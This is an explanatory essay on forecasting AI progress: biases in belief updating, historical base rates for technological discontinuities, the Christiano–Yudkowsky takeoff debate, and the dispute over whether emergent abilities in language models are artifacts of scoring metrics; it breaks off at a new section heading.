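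The gap between how strongly people react when forecasting and when judging the firm is better established than overreaction in forecasts. Forecasts no longer showed overreaction on average once the researchers excluded those that fell outside the range from 0 to 100 or moved in the wrong direction. They also showed no overreaction on average in a version where the news was only "up" or "down". In both cases, people still reacted more when forecasting than when judging the firm.

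This experiment also provides evidence of system neglect. When the standard deviation of monthly growth rose by 10 points, the right response to a given figure shrank by about 4.3 points. People's actual response shrank by 1.6 points when they judged the firm and by only 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero, when they forecast. Forecasters therefore almost completely ignored how noisy the figures were.

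### Limited attention as a common cause

Francesca Bastianello and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago have tried to bring these findings under one model. In Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, the strength of a signal depends on several features of the situation, and people start from what they are used to and adjust only partly to each feature:

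perceived feature = a × true value + (1 − a) × default

Here a is the attention a person pays to the feature, from 0 to 1, and the default comes from experience with similar problems.

*Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, an earlier presentation by Bastianello and Imas (2025), describes an experiment on firms' profits that varied the size of a surprise and its persistence, meaning the share that carries over into the next month. When surprises are more persistent, a high profit today is better evidence of a high profit next month but weaker evidence that the firm is a good one, because more of the profit may be due to luck carried over from earlier months.

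Participants who judged the type of firm behaved as if persistence were 0.6 whatever its true value, so their attention to it was zero. Forecasters had a default of 0.9 and an attention of 0.4. If true persistence was 0.1, a forecaster would have treated it as 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58, and expected more than half of a surprise to last when only a tenth of it would.

The model can produce the pattern in the card study, because people who neglect a single feature overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. But it can also produce a different pattern, in which a forecaster who notices the size of a surprise but neglects its persistence overreacts to short-lived surprises, and by more points to large ones than to small ones. This flexibility lets the model explain more of the evidence, but makes it harder to refute unless researchers measure attention and defaults separately,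 as Bastianello and Imas tried to do.

### One surprising score, two questions

Suppose a lab's models have gained three points per release on some scale. The trend predicts a score of 112 for the next model, but it scores 118. Before this result, the chance that progress had sped up was 5%, and a score of 118 is four times as likely if progress has sped up as if it hasn't. The following model will score 127 if progress has sped up, or 115 if the 118 was a fluke.

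The right probability of a regime shift is 17%, as in the earlier example with the same numbers, so the right forecast for the next model is 115 + 0.17 × 12, or about 117.1.

| Account | Has the regime changed? (right answer: 17%) | What will the next model score? (right answer: 117.1) |
|---|---|---|
| System neglect | More likely to be too high if the test is noisy and trend breaks are rare | The same |
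| Signal strength | Too low, about 14% | Slightly too low, 116.7, if people infer first |
| Complexity | Too high | Too high |
| Type of question | Too low | Often too high, with clusters at 118 and 127 |
| Limited attention | Too low, because flukes don't last | Too high, for the same reason |

The explanations conflict most on the first question. A diagnosticity of 4 is well above the switch point in the card study, so people who shade towards a middling strength should answer about 14%, provided they give the initial 5% its proper weight. The complexity model implies an answer above 17%, even with only two possibilities. Focusing on the speed-up raises the probability, and so does a pull towards 50%, because the right answer is far below that. Ba and colleagues observed a pattern consistent with this when one of two bags started with only a 30% chance. People overreacted to surprising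 balls when the diagnosticity was 2.3 or less, but underreacted when it was 4 or more, where the right answer was above 50%.

The signal-strength account can also predict overreaction if the score is weaker evidence about the regime than the example assumes. Augenblick and colleagues suggest, but do not directly test, that investors underreact to earnings news because it is strong evidence about a company's near future, and overreact to a string of such news because it is weak evidence about the long-run regime. A benchmark score can likewise be strong evidence about one model and weak evidence about the pace of the field. An observer could then underrate the model and overrate what it implies about AI progress.

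Most of the accounts suggest overreaction on the second question, but in different forms. If people use the shortcuts that Fan and colleagues found, their forecasts will bunch at 118, the score they have just seen, and at 127, the score that would follow if a speed-up were certain. A forecaster could give a speed-up a 14% chance and still predict 127. Shading alone would spread the forecasts smoothly around a value slightly below the right one.

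More possible explanations would change the predictions again. If a faulty test could also produce the score, and the score is more likely with a faulty test than with a speed-up, the complexity model predicts that people who think of a fault will focus on it. They could then become too sceptical of the result.

### An experiment on AI forecasters

An experiment would need to use invented labs, so that the right answers are known. Researchers could recruit people who regularly forecast AI progress, show them score histories generated by a known process, and tell them how noisy the test is and how often trends break. The example above would be a good first case, because answers well below 17% would count against the complexity model, and answers well above 17% would count against the signal-strength account.

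They could then change one thing at a time:

- The transition probability, with the diagnosticity held fixed. System neglect predicts that forecasters will overreact more when breaks are rare. The signal-strength account gives no reason for them to weigh the score differently.
- The number of explanations, with and without a cue to the one that fits best. The complexity model predicts that extra explanations will increase overreaction when the cue is present and increase underreaction when it is absent.
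- The question. Half the forecasters would give the probability of a regime shift first and half would predict the next score first. If they all inferred first and then forecast, their two answers would agree.
- How long flukes last. The limited-attention model predicts that when flukes fade quickly, people will be too slow to see a regime shift and too quick to raise their forecasts.

As in Massey and Wu's second study, the cases compared should share the same right answer.

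The researchers should also ask for the probability of each possible next score instead of a single predicted score. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) uses this kind of answer to separate several biases within one person. Its experiment found large differences between individuals, with optimism and pessimism among the main causes. This matters especially for AI forecasters, because many of them have strong hopes or fears about fast progress, and either could be mistaken for a misjudgement of the evidence.

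## How often technologies really jump

AI forecasters have to estimate the transition probability from a base rate, the frequency of real jumps in comparable cases. The best-known attempt to count such jumps comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term future of AI.

### Counting jumps in years of progress

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on its website and searching for images of abrupt-looking graphs. It then looked for related measures with usable historical data and dropped many suggestions that had none, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It ended up with 38 trends, including ship size, the price of books and the ratings of chess programs.

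They expressed the size of each jump as the number of years by which it beat the old trend:

jump = (new value − last value) / previous yearly rate − years since the last value

If earlier progress looked exponential, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values. A jump of ten years or more counts as substantial and one of a hundred years or more as large. A researcher also called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a definite departure from it.

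The George Washington Bridge in New York is a simple example of a jump. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the record span of a suspension bridge as 176 metres in 1826 and 564 metres in 1929, an average gain of 3.77 metres a year. In 1931 the new bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres. At the old rate, a gain of 500 metres would have taken 133 years. It took two, so the bridge was at least 131 years ahead of the trend.

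AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) reports 88 substantial jumps in 20 of the 38 trends it examined. Of those jumps, 39 were large, but only 14 of the large ones were also robust. Ten events produced those 14, since one event can cause jumps in several trends.

Nuclear weapons produced the most famous jump. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half to about twice the power of TNT by weight, which is two doublings. The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, or eleven more doublings at once. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, and at more than 3,000 under two other ways of fitting the trend.

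*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that a trend had, on average, a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump. Such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but 14% of all progress.

Of the 15 trends with at least one sharp change in growth rate, 14 had such a change coincide with a jump. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. An observer who has just seen a jump needs the reverse figure, the share of jumps that came with a sharp change in growth rate. Each of the 14 trends had at least one such jump, so the share is at least 14 of 88, or 16%.

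### How far to trust the count

The researchers were looking for jumps, so the frequencies they found are probably too high for technology in general, and AI Impacts treats them as a loose upper bound. The result also depended on how long they looked. When AI Impacts wrote *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, before completing the investigation, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress and thought them rare. Grace later concluded that they were more common than that, partly because the team kept finding them where it hadn't expected any.

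The choice of measure and of the earlier trend matters even more. The table's figures come from AI Impacts and Grace, except the bridge's entry in the last column, which is recalculated from Korzekwa's figures.

| Event | Measure | Jump | With another measure or fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 years | No clear progress in explosive power per dollar |
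| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 years | Slower than a ship for messages over about 1,400 words |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 years | 11 to 13 years if ship size was already accelerating |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest suspension span | At least 131 years | At least 54 years if spans grew by a fixed percentage |

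Gaps in the early records can also create apparent jumps. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 register as jumps of over a thousand years each, but AI Impacts warns that ignorance of what came before could easily explain both. Long, poorly documented periods make jumps look rarer than they are. Pooling all the years in all the trends, instead of averaging the trends' separate rates, lowers the frequency of jumps to around 0.02% a year.

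Judging whole technologies instead of graphs doesn't avoid these problems. *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* reproduces a list that classes aviation as a big plausible discontinuity because of the Wright brothers. AI Impacts' airspeed records start with the Wrights in 1903, so they can't show that jump. The only jump of more than ten years in those records is a 19-year jump in 1956.

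For AI, the worst problem is the yardstick. At the long-run pace of METR's time horizon, a ten-year jump would multiply the horizon by hundreds of thousands. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was only about half a year ahead of trend. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a major contest in 2012. But a test this insensitive would also have missed nearly everything that AI forecasters now argue about. (In the smooth chess record, Grace found a point four years ahead of trend "eye-catching".)

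### Does a slightly worse version come first?

A base rate drawn from past technologies is useful only if AI resembles them. In September 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, debated whether it does (transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

Christiano expects that before any extremely powerful AI there will be a slightly worse one with nearly as much effect on the world, mainly because of competition. If a project can transform the world for some sum of money, somebody probably had good reason to spend half as much on a weaker version six months earlier. When many well-funded groups work on the same thing, they take the easy gains as soon as these appear, so nobody gets far ahead. Big jumps happen where few people were trying. Christiano's example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's laboratory DeepMind. Individual programmers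 had set the earlier records, and even when a large lab arrived, the jump was only "a few years".

Yudkowsky accepts that a new technology nearly always has a precursor but denies that the precursor has nearly the same effect. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies out if each fission sets off an average of 0.999 further fissions, and grows if the average is 1.001. The first working pile had an almost-working predecessor an hour earlier. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but far less than a tenth of the human impact. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions as Bitcoin did.

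Yudkowsky also doubts that competition prevents jumps, because investors often don't know where the next breakthrough lies. The Wright brothers' aircraft and the first atomic pile were odd prototypes on the edge of large fields, and the money spent elsewhere in transport and weapons did not produce a slightly worse version first.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether many researchers will already be working where the next big gain in AI lies, and whether a small gain in ability can carry a system over a threshold in what it can do to the world. Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are. Yudkowsky replies that the example still proves that a small change in the design of an intelligence can open up a huge range of new skills.

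The historical cases are less one-sided than either Christiano or Yudkowsky suggests. Christiano's reply about the Wright brothers, quoted in the discussion by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, is that aircraft had to get much better before they mattered, and became an industry along the way. Grace's figures support this. The first Wright aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. Aircraft got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly that far. When their range reached about 1,600 miles in 1919, they were around four times as fast as the ships, and the record jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. This fits Yudkowsky's description of a threshold, but anyone following the range and speed of aircraft could have seen it coming.

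Nuclear weapons are Yudkowsky's best case. AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump to the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy, so the chain reaction isn't what makes the case strong. The Manhattan Project also cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research, which fits Christiano's view that progress jumps when spending does. But the project shows that a government may spend that much on a new technology before anybody has profited from a weaker version.

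The most systematic evidence favours Christiano. AI Impacts (2015) found large jumps in 11 of 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, but in none of six trends in measures close to a product's actual purpose. One would expect this if people make steady progress on the things they are really trying to improve. But six trends is a small sample, and it isn't obvious whether an AI benchmark is more like a product feature or a measure of purpose.

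### Scoring the predictions

Christiano complained during the debate that Yudkowsky cited past events as support for his view without having said in advance what would happen. In a second transcript, from November 2021 (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021), Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned Atari games from very little play, would falsify Christiano's view if the report was true. But neither of them had made a forecast that the result could confirm or refute.

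Christiano and Yudkowsky managed one clear-cut bet, on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that he gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI said its model had worked under human time limits and without tools, according to a statement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025). Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

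Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so somebody who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on questions of this kind. That is a modest gain, and both had thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano had also said that losing would raise his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, which implies a diagnosticity of 2.3. This is in tension with his remark in the same post that the bet provided little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving.

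The way the medal came about seems closer to Christiano's view, because a slightly worse system came first. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written before the 2025 contest, started from Google's AlphaProof, which had helped solve four of the six problems at the 2024 contest. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already do, and that the sixth was much harder. Still, all of this happened sooner than Christiano thought likely.

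Two looser guesses by Christiano went badly. One was that competitors would erode Nvidia's large markup on AI chips. Nvidia's gross margin rose from about 65% in the financial year when he made the guess to about 75% three years later. This matters for the wider argument, which relies on rivals catching up quickly. The other guess was that revenue from OpenAI's coding model Codex would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Starting in 2022, that would give at most $160 million in 2026, but Anthropic reported in late 2025 that its coding tool Claude Code alone was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Christiano underestimated how fast revenue would grow, though fast growth can still be smooth.

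Yudkowsky has fewer misses because he ruled out less. For example, he would not have been greatly surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years or improved massively within two. His central disagreement with Christiano remains open. Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and neither has happened.

### Choosing a reference class

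A forecaster who wants a base rate for AI has to choose which cases to compare it with, and the history doesn't determine that choice. Suppose a year's results are four times as likely if the trend broke that year as if it didn't. The table applies Bayes' rule to this evidence, using base rates from three reference classes.

| Reference class | Record | Chance of a break per year | Chance after the results |
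|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | AI Impacts' average for large, robust jumps | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Software | No ten-year jump in 34 years of chess ratings | 0% to 8.4% | 0% to 27% |
| Language models since 2020 | One break in seven years, in late 2024 | 14% | 40% |

With the first base rate, the odds go from 1:999 to 4:999. With the third, they go from 1:6 to 4:6. Two people could therefore read the same results, both update correctly and end up with probabilities a hundredfold apart, and each would think the other had badly misjudged the evidence. To get above 50%, someone starting from the first base rate would need five independent results of this strength, while someone starting from the third would need only two.

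None of the three classes is satisfactory. The first counts jumps equal to a hundred years' progress, so it is much too strict for somebody asking whether AI progress has sped up by half. The chess record contains no jumps, but 34 years without one can't justify a probability of zero, and the 8.4% in the table is the 95% upper confidence bound on the yearly rate. The class of language models is the most relevant, but it contains only one break in seven years, which is compatible with a yearly chance anywhere from 0.4% to 58%. People were also drawn to this class partly because they already knew about the break, and the same selection problem affects AI Impacts' trends.

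Measuring the rate per year rather than per release also accounts for much of the gap. At a dozen important AI releases a year, one break in seven years is about one in 84 releases, or 1.2%. AI Impacts' figure per data point is 1.4%. The two figures are close partly by luck, since they measure different kinds of event, but the comparison shows how a rate per year can mislead when one field produces new records every month and another every decade.

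A forecaster who can't choose between classes can give each some weight. With equal weight on the first and third, the estimated chance of a break rises from 7.2% before the results to 24% after them. Averaging the two classes' separate estimates after the results would give only 20%, which is too low because surprising results are also some evidence that AI belongs in the class where breaks are common.

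## Emergent abilities and the effect of the metric

The best-documented claims of jumps in AI capabilities are about jumps that appear as models get larger, rather than over time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. It defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. It added that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models. A year later, three researchers at Stanford argued that many of these jumps came from the way the tasks were scored.

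### The claims of 2022

One example was three-digit arithmetic. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over a wide range of sizes, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion.

Another was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, beat guessing at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times GPT-3's training compute. The suspicion proved wrong but was not unreasonable, because scores can stay flat either when a design can't do the task or when the models are still too small.

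These thresholds vary between model families. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat guessing where much larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and changes to the architecture may explain the difference. The threshold of 13 billion parameters for arithmetic is therefore specific to the GPT-3 models.

### Breakthroughness and linearity

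Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that 450 researchers had put together, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). Its creators used two measures to sort tasks by the shape of their scores:

breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared step)

linearity = (highest score − lowest score) / √(mean squared step)

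A step is the change in score from one model size to the next. Both measures are negative when the model with the highest score is smaller than the model with the lowest. One large step among many small ones raises the mean squared step but hardly affects the median squared step, so a sudden rise produces high breakthroughness and low linearity. The scores below are invented.

| Scores, from smallest to largest model | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
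|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 80 | 79 | 2.1 |
| 25.0, 25.1, 25.0, 25.1, 28.0 | 30 | 2.1 |

The third row could be a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing earns 25%. The largest model's three extra points may be luck, yet the row gets a much higher breakthroughness than the first row, with its steady 80-point rise. High breakthroughness is therefore only a reason to look more closely. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found that the two measures weren't enough to classify tasks, and also checked the curves by eye.

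### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the way a language model writes. It produces one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or a digit. Their argument has four premises:

1. As models grow, their loss, which measures how badly they predict the next token, falls smoothly.
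2. The chance p that a model gets a token right therefore rises smoothly.
3. An exact-match test gives credit only if all L tokens of the answer are right.
4. Errors on different tokens are roughly independent.

It follows that

score ≈ p^L

The table shows what this does to a steady improvement.

| Accuracy per token | Score on 5-token answers | Score on 20-token answers | Average errors in 20 tokens |
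|---|---|---|---|
| .70 | 17% | 0.1% | 6 |
| .80 | 33% | 1.2% | 4 |
| .90 | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| .95 | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| .99 | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

On 20-token answers, raising the accuracy per token from .70 to .80 adds about one point to the score, while raising it from .90 to .99 adds 70 points. A reader who saw only the third column might conclude that the ability appeared suddenly. The last column shows errors falling steadily for the same models.

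Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score zero on a test of 100 items about 90% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 1.2% will do so about 30% of the time. A researcher would need about 3,000 items to have a 95% chance of seeing even one correct answer from the first model. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) instead proposes sampling answers until one or two are correct and estimating the success rate from the number of attempts. The method suits tasks on which guessing almost never works, so it can't be used on ordinary multiple-choice tests.

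The fourth premise is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and this changes the size of the effect. If a model tended to get answers entirely right or entirely wrong, its exact-match score would be close to p, and the curve would be no steeper than the one for single tokens. Real tasks presumably fall in between. The effect also depends on answer length. With five-token answers, a model with .70 accuracy per token already scores 17%, so a score near zero requires much lower accuracy.

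Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, because the model only has to pick one option. The usual rule gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and none otherwise. With two options, a model that moves from 49% to 51% on the right one goes from zero to full marks. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared gap between that probability and 100%, barely changes, from .26 to .24. The average score across a test jumps only if many questions switch at about the same model size. If they switch at different sizes, the average rises gradually.

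### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Under exact match, scores jumped on answers of four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to make an answer correct. On this measure, the models improved steadily with size. When the researchers generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

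The larger test sets are better evidence because they directly contradict the idea that the smaller models lacked the ability. The steady curve is less convincing because only four model sizes were available, and the largest, at 175 billion parameters, was 26 times as big as the next. Wei and colleagues had put the jump in four- and five-digit addition at 175 billion, so it would fall inside that gap, where four points can't show whether the improvement was steady.

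The second test used published BIG-bench results. If the jumps came from the models themselves, they should appear under any reasonable scoring rule. But of 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence by the breakthroughness measure. Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities involved only four metrics, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

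That 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench used the two metrics. If nine in ten tasks used them, about nine in ten jumps would appear under them even if the metric made no difference. Many of the other metrics, such as the gender bias scores, look specialised and may apply to only a few tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing metrics on the same tasks. They took tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grading and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

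They also point out that BIG-bench gives jumps many chances to appear by luck. Its 220 or more tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families make some 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million, which appears to be a slip). If one combination in a thousand produced a jump by luck, a search through all of them would find about 88. A jump is therefore weaker evidence when it was found by searching many combinations, just as a startling score is when a company picks it from many tests.

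For the third test, the researchers tried to create jumps in models that process images, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters did the same when they got credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but not how often this had happened with language models.

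### Evidence that the metric is not the whole story

Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that exact-match scoring may make a series of small improvements look like emergence. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss improved with model size even while the ordinary scores stayed close to chance. So a year before the Stanford paper appeared, careful readers already had reason to doubt that the models themselves had improved suddenly.

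Wei and colleagues did not think the lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps. They rescored three tasks with written answers using every metric BIG-bench provided, including several that give partial credit, and all three tasks still showed a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations weaken this evidence, because two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can themselves rise sharply when the error rate falls only a little. BLEU, for example, compares runs of up to four words, so a perfect three-word answer, which has no run of four, can score zero.

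*Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei's 2023 reply, gives evidence from the loss, which is harder to dismiss. On a task in which models convert text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss has a large kink at the model size where the scores jump. This undermines the first premise. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to model size, data and compute, mostly describe the average loss over a large body of text, which can fall smoothly even when the loss on one task does not.

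Wei also cites tasks on which scores get worse over several model sizes before rising sharply. The formula p^L can't explain the decline, because a higher accuracy per token always produces a higher score. Either the models really got worse at the task over those sizes, or something other than exact-match scoring lowered their scores.

In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but in the final version they called it possibly responsible for some of the claimed ones. In both versions, they state that nothing in the paper means large language models cannot display emergent abilities.

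The argument does show that a score can jump even when the model's underlying skill improves smoothly. In Bayesian terms, this lowers the diagnosticity of a jump under exact match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a jump appears 90% of the time if the skill has jumped and 60% of the time if it has improved smoothly. The diagnosticity is then 90/60, or 1.5, and someone who started with a 10% belief in a real jump should move to about 14%. If a jump in the loss on the task appears 80% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, its diagnosticity is 8, and the same person should move from 10% to about 47%.

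### When only a correct answer counts

Even if the scoring rule creates the jump, it may be the right rule. In Wei's example, a user who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no more useful for being close. Similarly, a program with one wrong character may not run. If a 20-step job fails whenever any step fails, a model that improves from 80% to 95% reliability per step goes from finishing about 1% of such jobs to 36%. This gradual improvement gives users a capability they effectively didn't have before.

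Yudkowsky used the nuclear pile to illustrate this kind of threshold. A model can cross one without a regime shift in the process that improves the models. Announcing that AI research has sped up would therefore be an overreaction, but an observer who dismisses the jump as an artifact may be unprepared for what the model can now do.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that people may judge answers by a threshold. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on an all-or-nothing metric but improves continuously on a finer one. The answer depends on what the term is for. Somebody studying how training works should prefer the finer metric, but somebody deciding whether a model can safely run a laboratory procedure needs to know how often it gets every step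 right.

### Smooth does not mean predictable

*AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, drew a much stronger conclusion from the 2023 paper. It told readers not to worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, and quoted Schaeffer: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

The experiments don't support this, because a curve that looks smooth once all the results are in was not necessarily predictable beforehand. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to have an accuracy per token of .95, give or take .03. That is a fairly precise forecast, but on 20-token answers it allows any score from 19% to 67%. The forecaster also needs to know how strongly errors on different tokens are correlated, and needs to have measured the smaller models on many more items than most tests contain.

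Wei similarly wrote in 2023 that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the score that people care about, but had seen no substantial evidence that any could. Developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, but Wei wrote that some other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when, and that in this sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

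Measuring performance at more points doesn't remove the difficulty of prediction. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* followed six breakthrough tasks during training instead of comparing only finished models. Performance grew fairly smoothly, but the paper still describes the learning curve of any particular task as hard to predict.

The three Stanford researchers later helped to explain this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, the paper measured how closely results tracked training compute at each step from the model's raw probabilities to its score.

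On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, they began with the probability that a model assigned to the right answer out of everything it could have written. For about 90% of questions, this probability correlated with compute at above .75. When they considered only the options offered in the question, the share of such questions fell to 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little or no difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the share further.

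Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on how a model divides its probability among the wrong options. If a model gives 40% to the right option out of four, it answers correctly when each of the others gets 20%, but incorrectly when a single wrong option gets 60%. For a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the effects didn't cancel out over many questions. So the Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023, did not make scores predictable.

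Later work has found the same difficulty more widely. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on how task performance changes as loss falls. It found a close fit to a simple linear trend only 39% of the time, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric can ease or worsen the problem of emergence, but that extrapolation remains hard even with carefully constructed metrics. *Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026) also reports that good metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. Researchers have tried to explain the rest with thresholds in the loss and, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), with chance differences between training runs.

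## What later experiments found about emergent abilities

The 2023 dispute was largely about how to score a given set of models. Since then, researchers have experimented on the models themselves. They have given every model the same practice for a test, trained one model hundreds of times, and copied parts of a later version of a model into an earlier one. Some jumps remain when the metric changes, but where they occur depends on the training data and partly on luck, so the results fit neither side of the dispute well.

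### Thresholds in the loss

Model size is a crude measure of how much a model has learned. LLaMA-13B used less training compute than the much larger GPT-3 but outscored it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, because it had trained on more and better text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore plots scores against pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting its training text.

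"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" (2024) reports on more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 datasets, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the maths problems of GSM8K in both languages), models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

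On the two exams, the threshold also appeared under continuous metrics. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but this may only mean that the models' guesses became less lopsided, so it doesn't necessarily support the 2023 argument. Lower scores are better, and this version of the score adds up the squared errors on all four options, so a model that gives each option 25% scores .75² + 3 × .25² = .75. The models did no better than that until the loss reached the threshold.

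A threshold in the loss implies a threshold in size. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss L of a model with N parameters is roughly

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^a

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and N₀ and a are constants fitted to the data. A model reaches a threshold loss of η when

N = N₀ / (η − L∞)^(1/a)

Training a model of a given size on more text lowers its loss, so smaller models can cross the threshold. This may be one reason GPT-3 and LaMDA models learned three-digit arithmetic at such different sizes.

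The figure of 2.2 doesn't apply to other developers' models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits it into tokens. The theory also doesn't predict the threshold for a new task. Du and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict all of a model's abilities by extrapolating from models with a higher loss.

Another early reply, by Lu and colleagues, linked emergent abilities to in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from its prompt without further training. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out that in-context learning need not improve abruptly as models get larger. It also describes an experiment in which abruptly switching a model to another language during training nearly destroyed its in-context learning within 2,000 steps. The model still learned the new language, but abilities that depended on in-context learning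 did not appear.

### Training for the test

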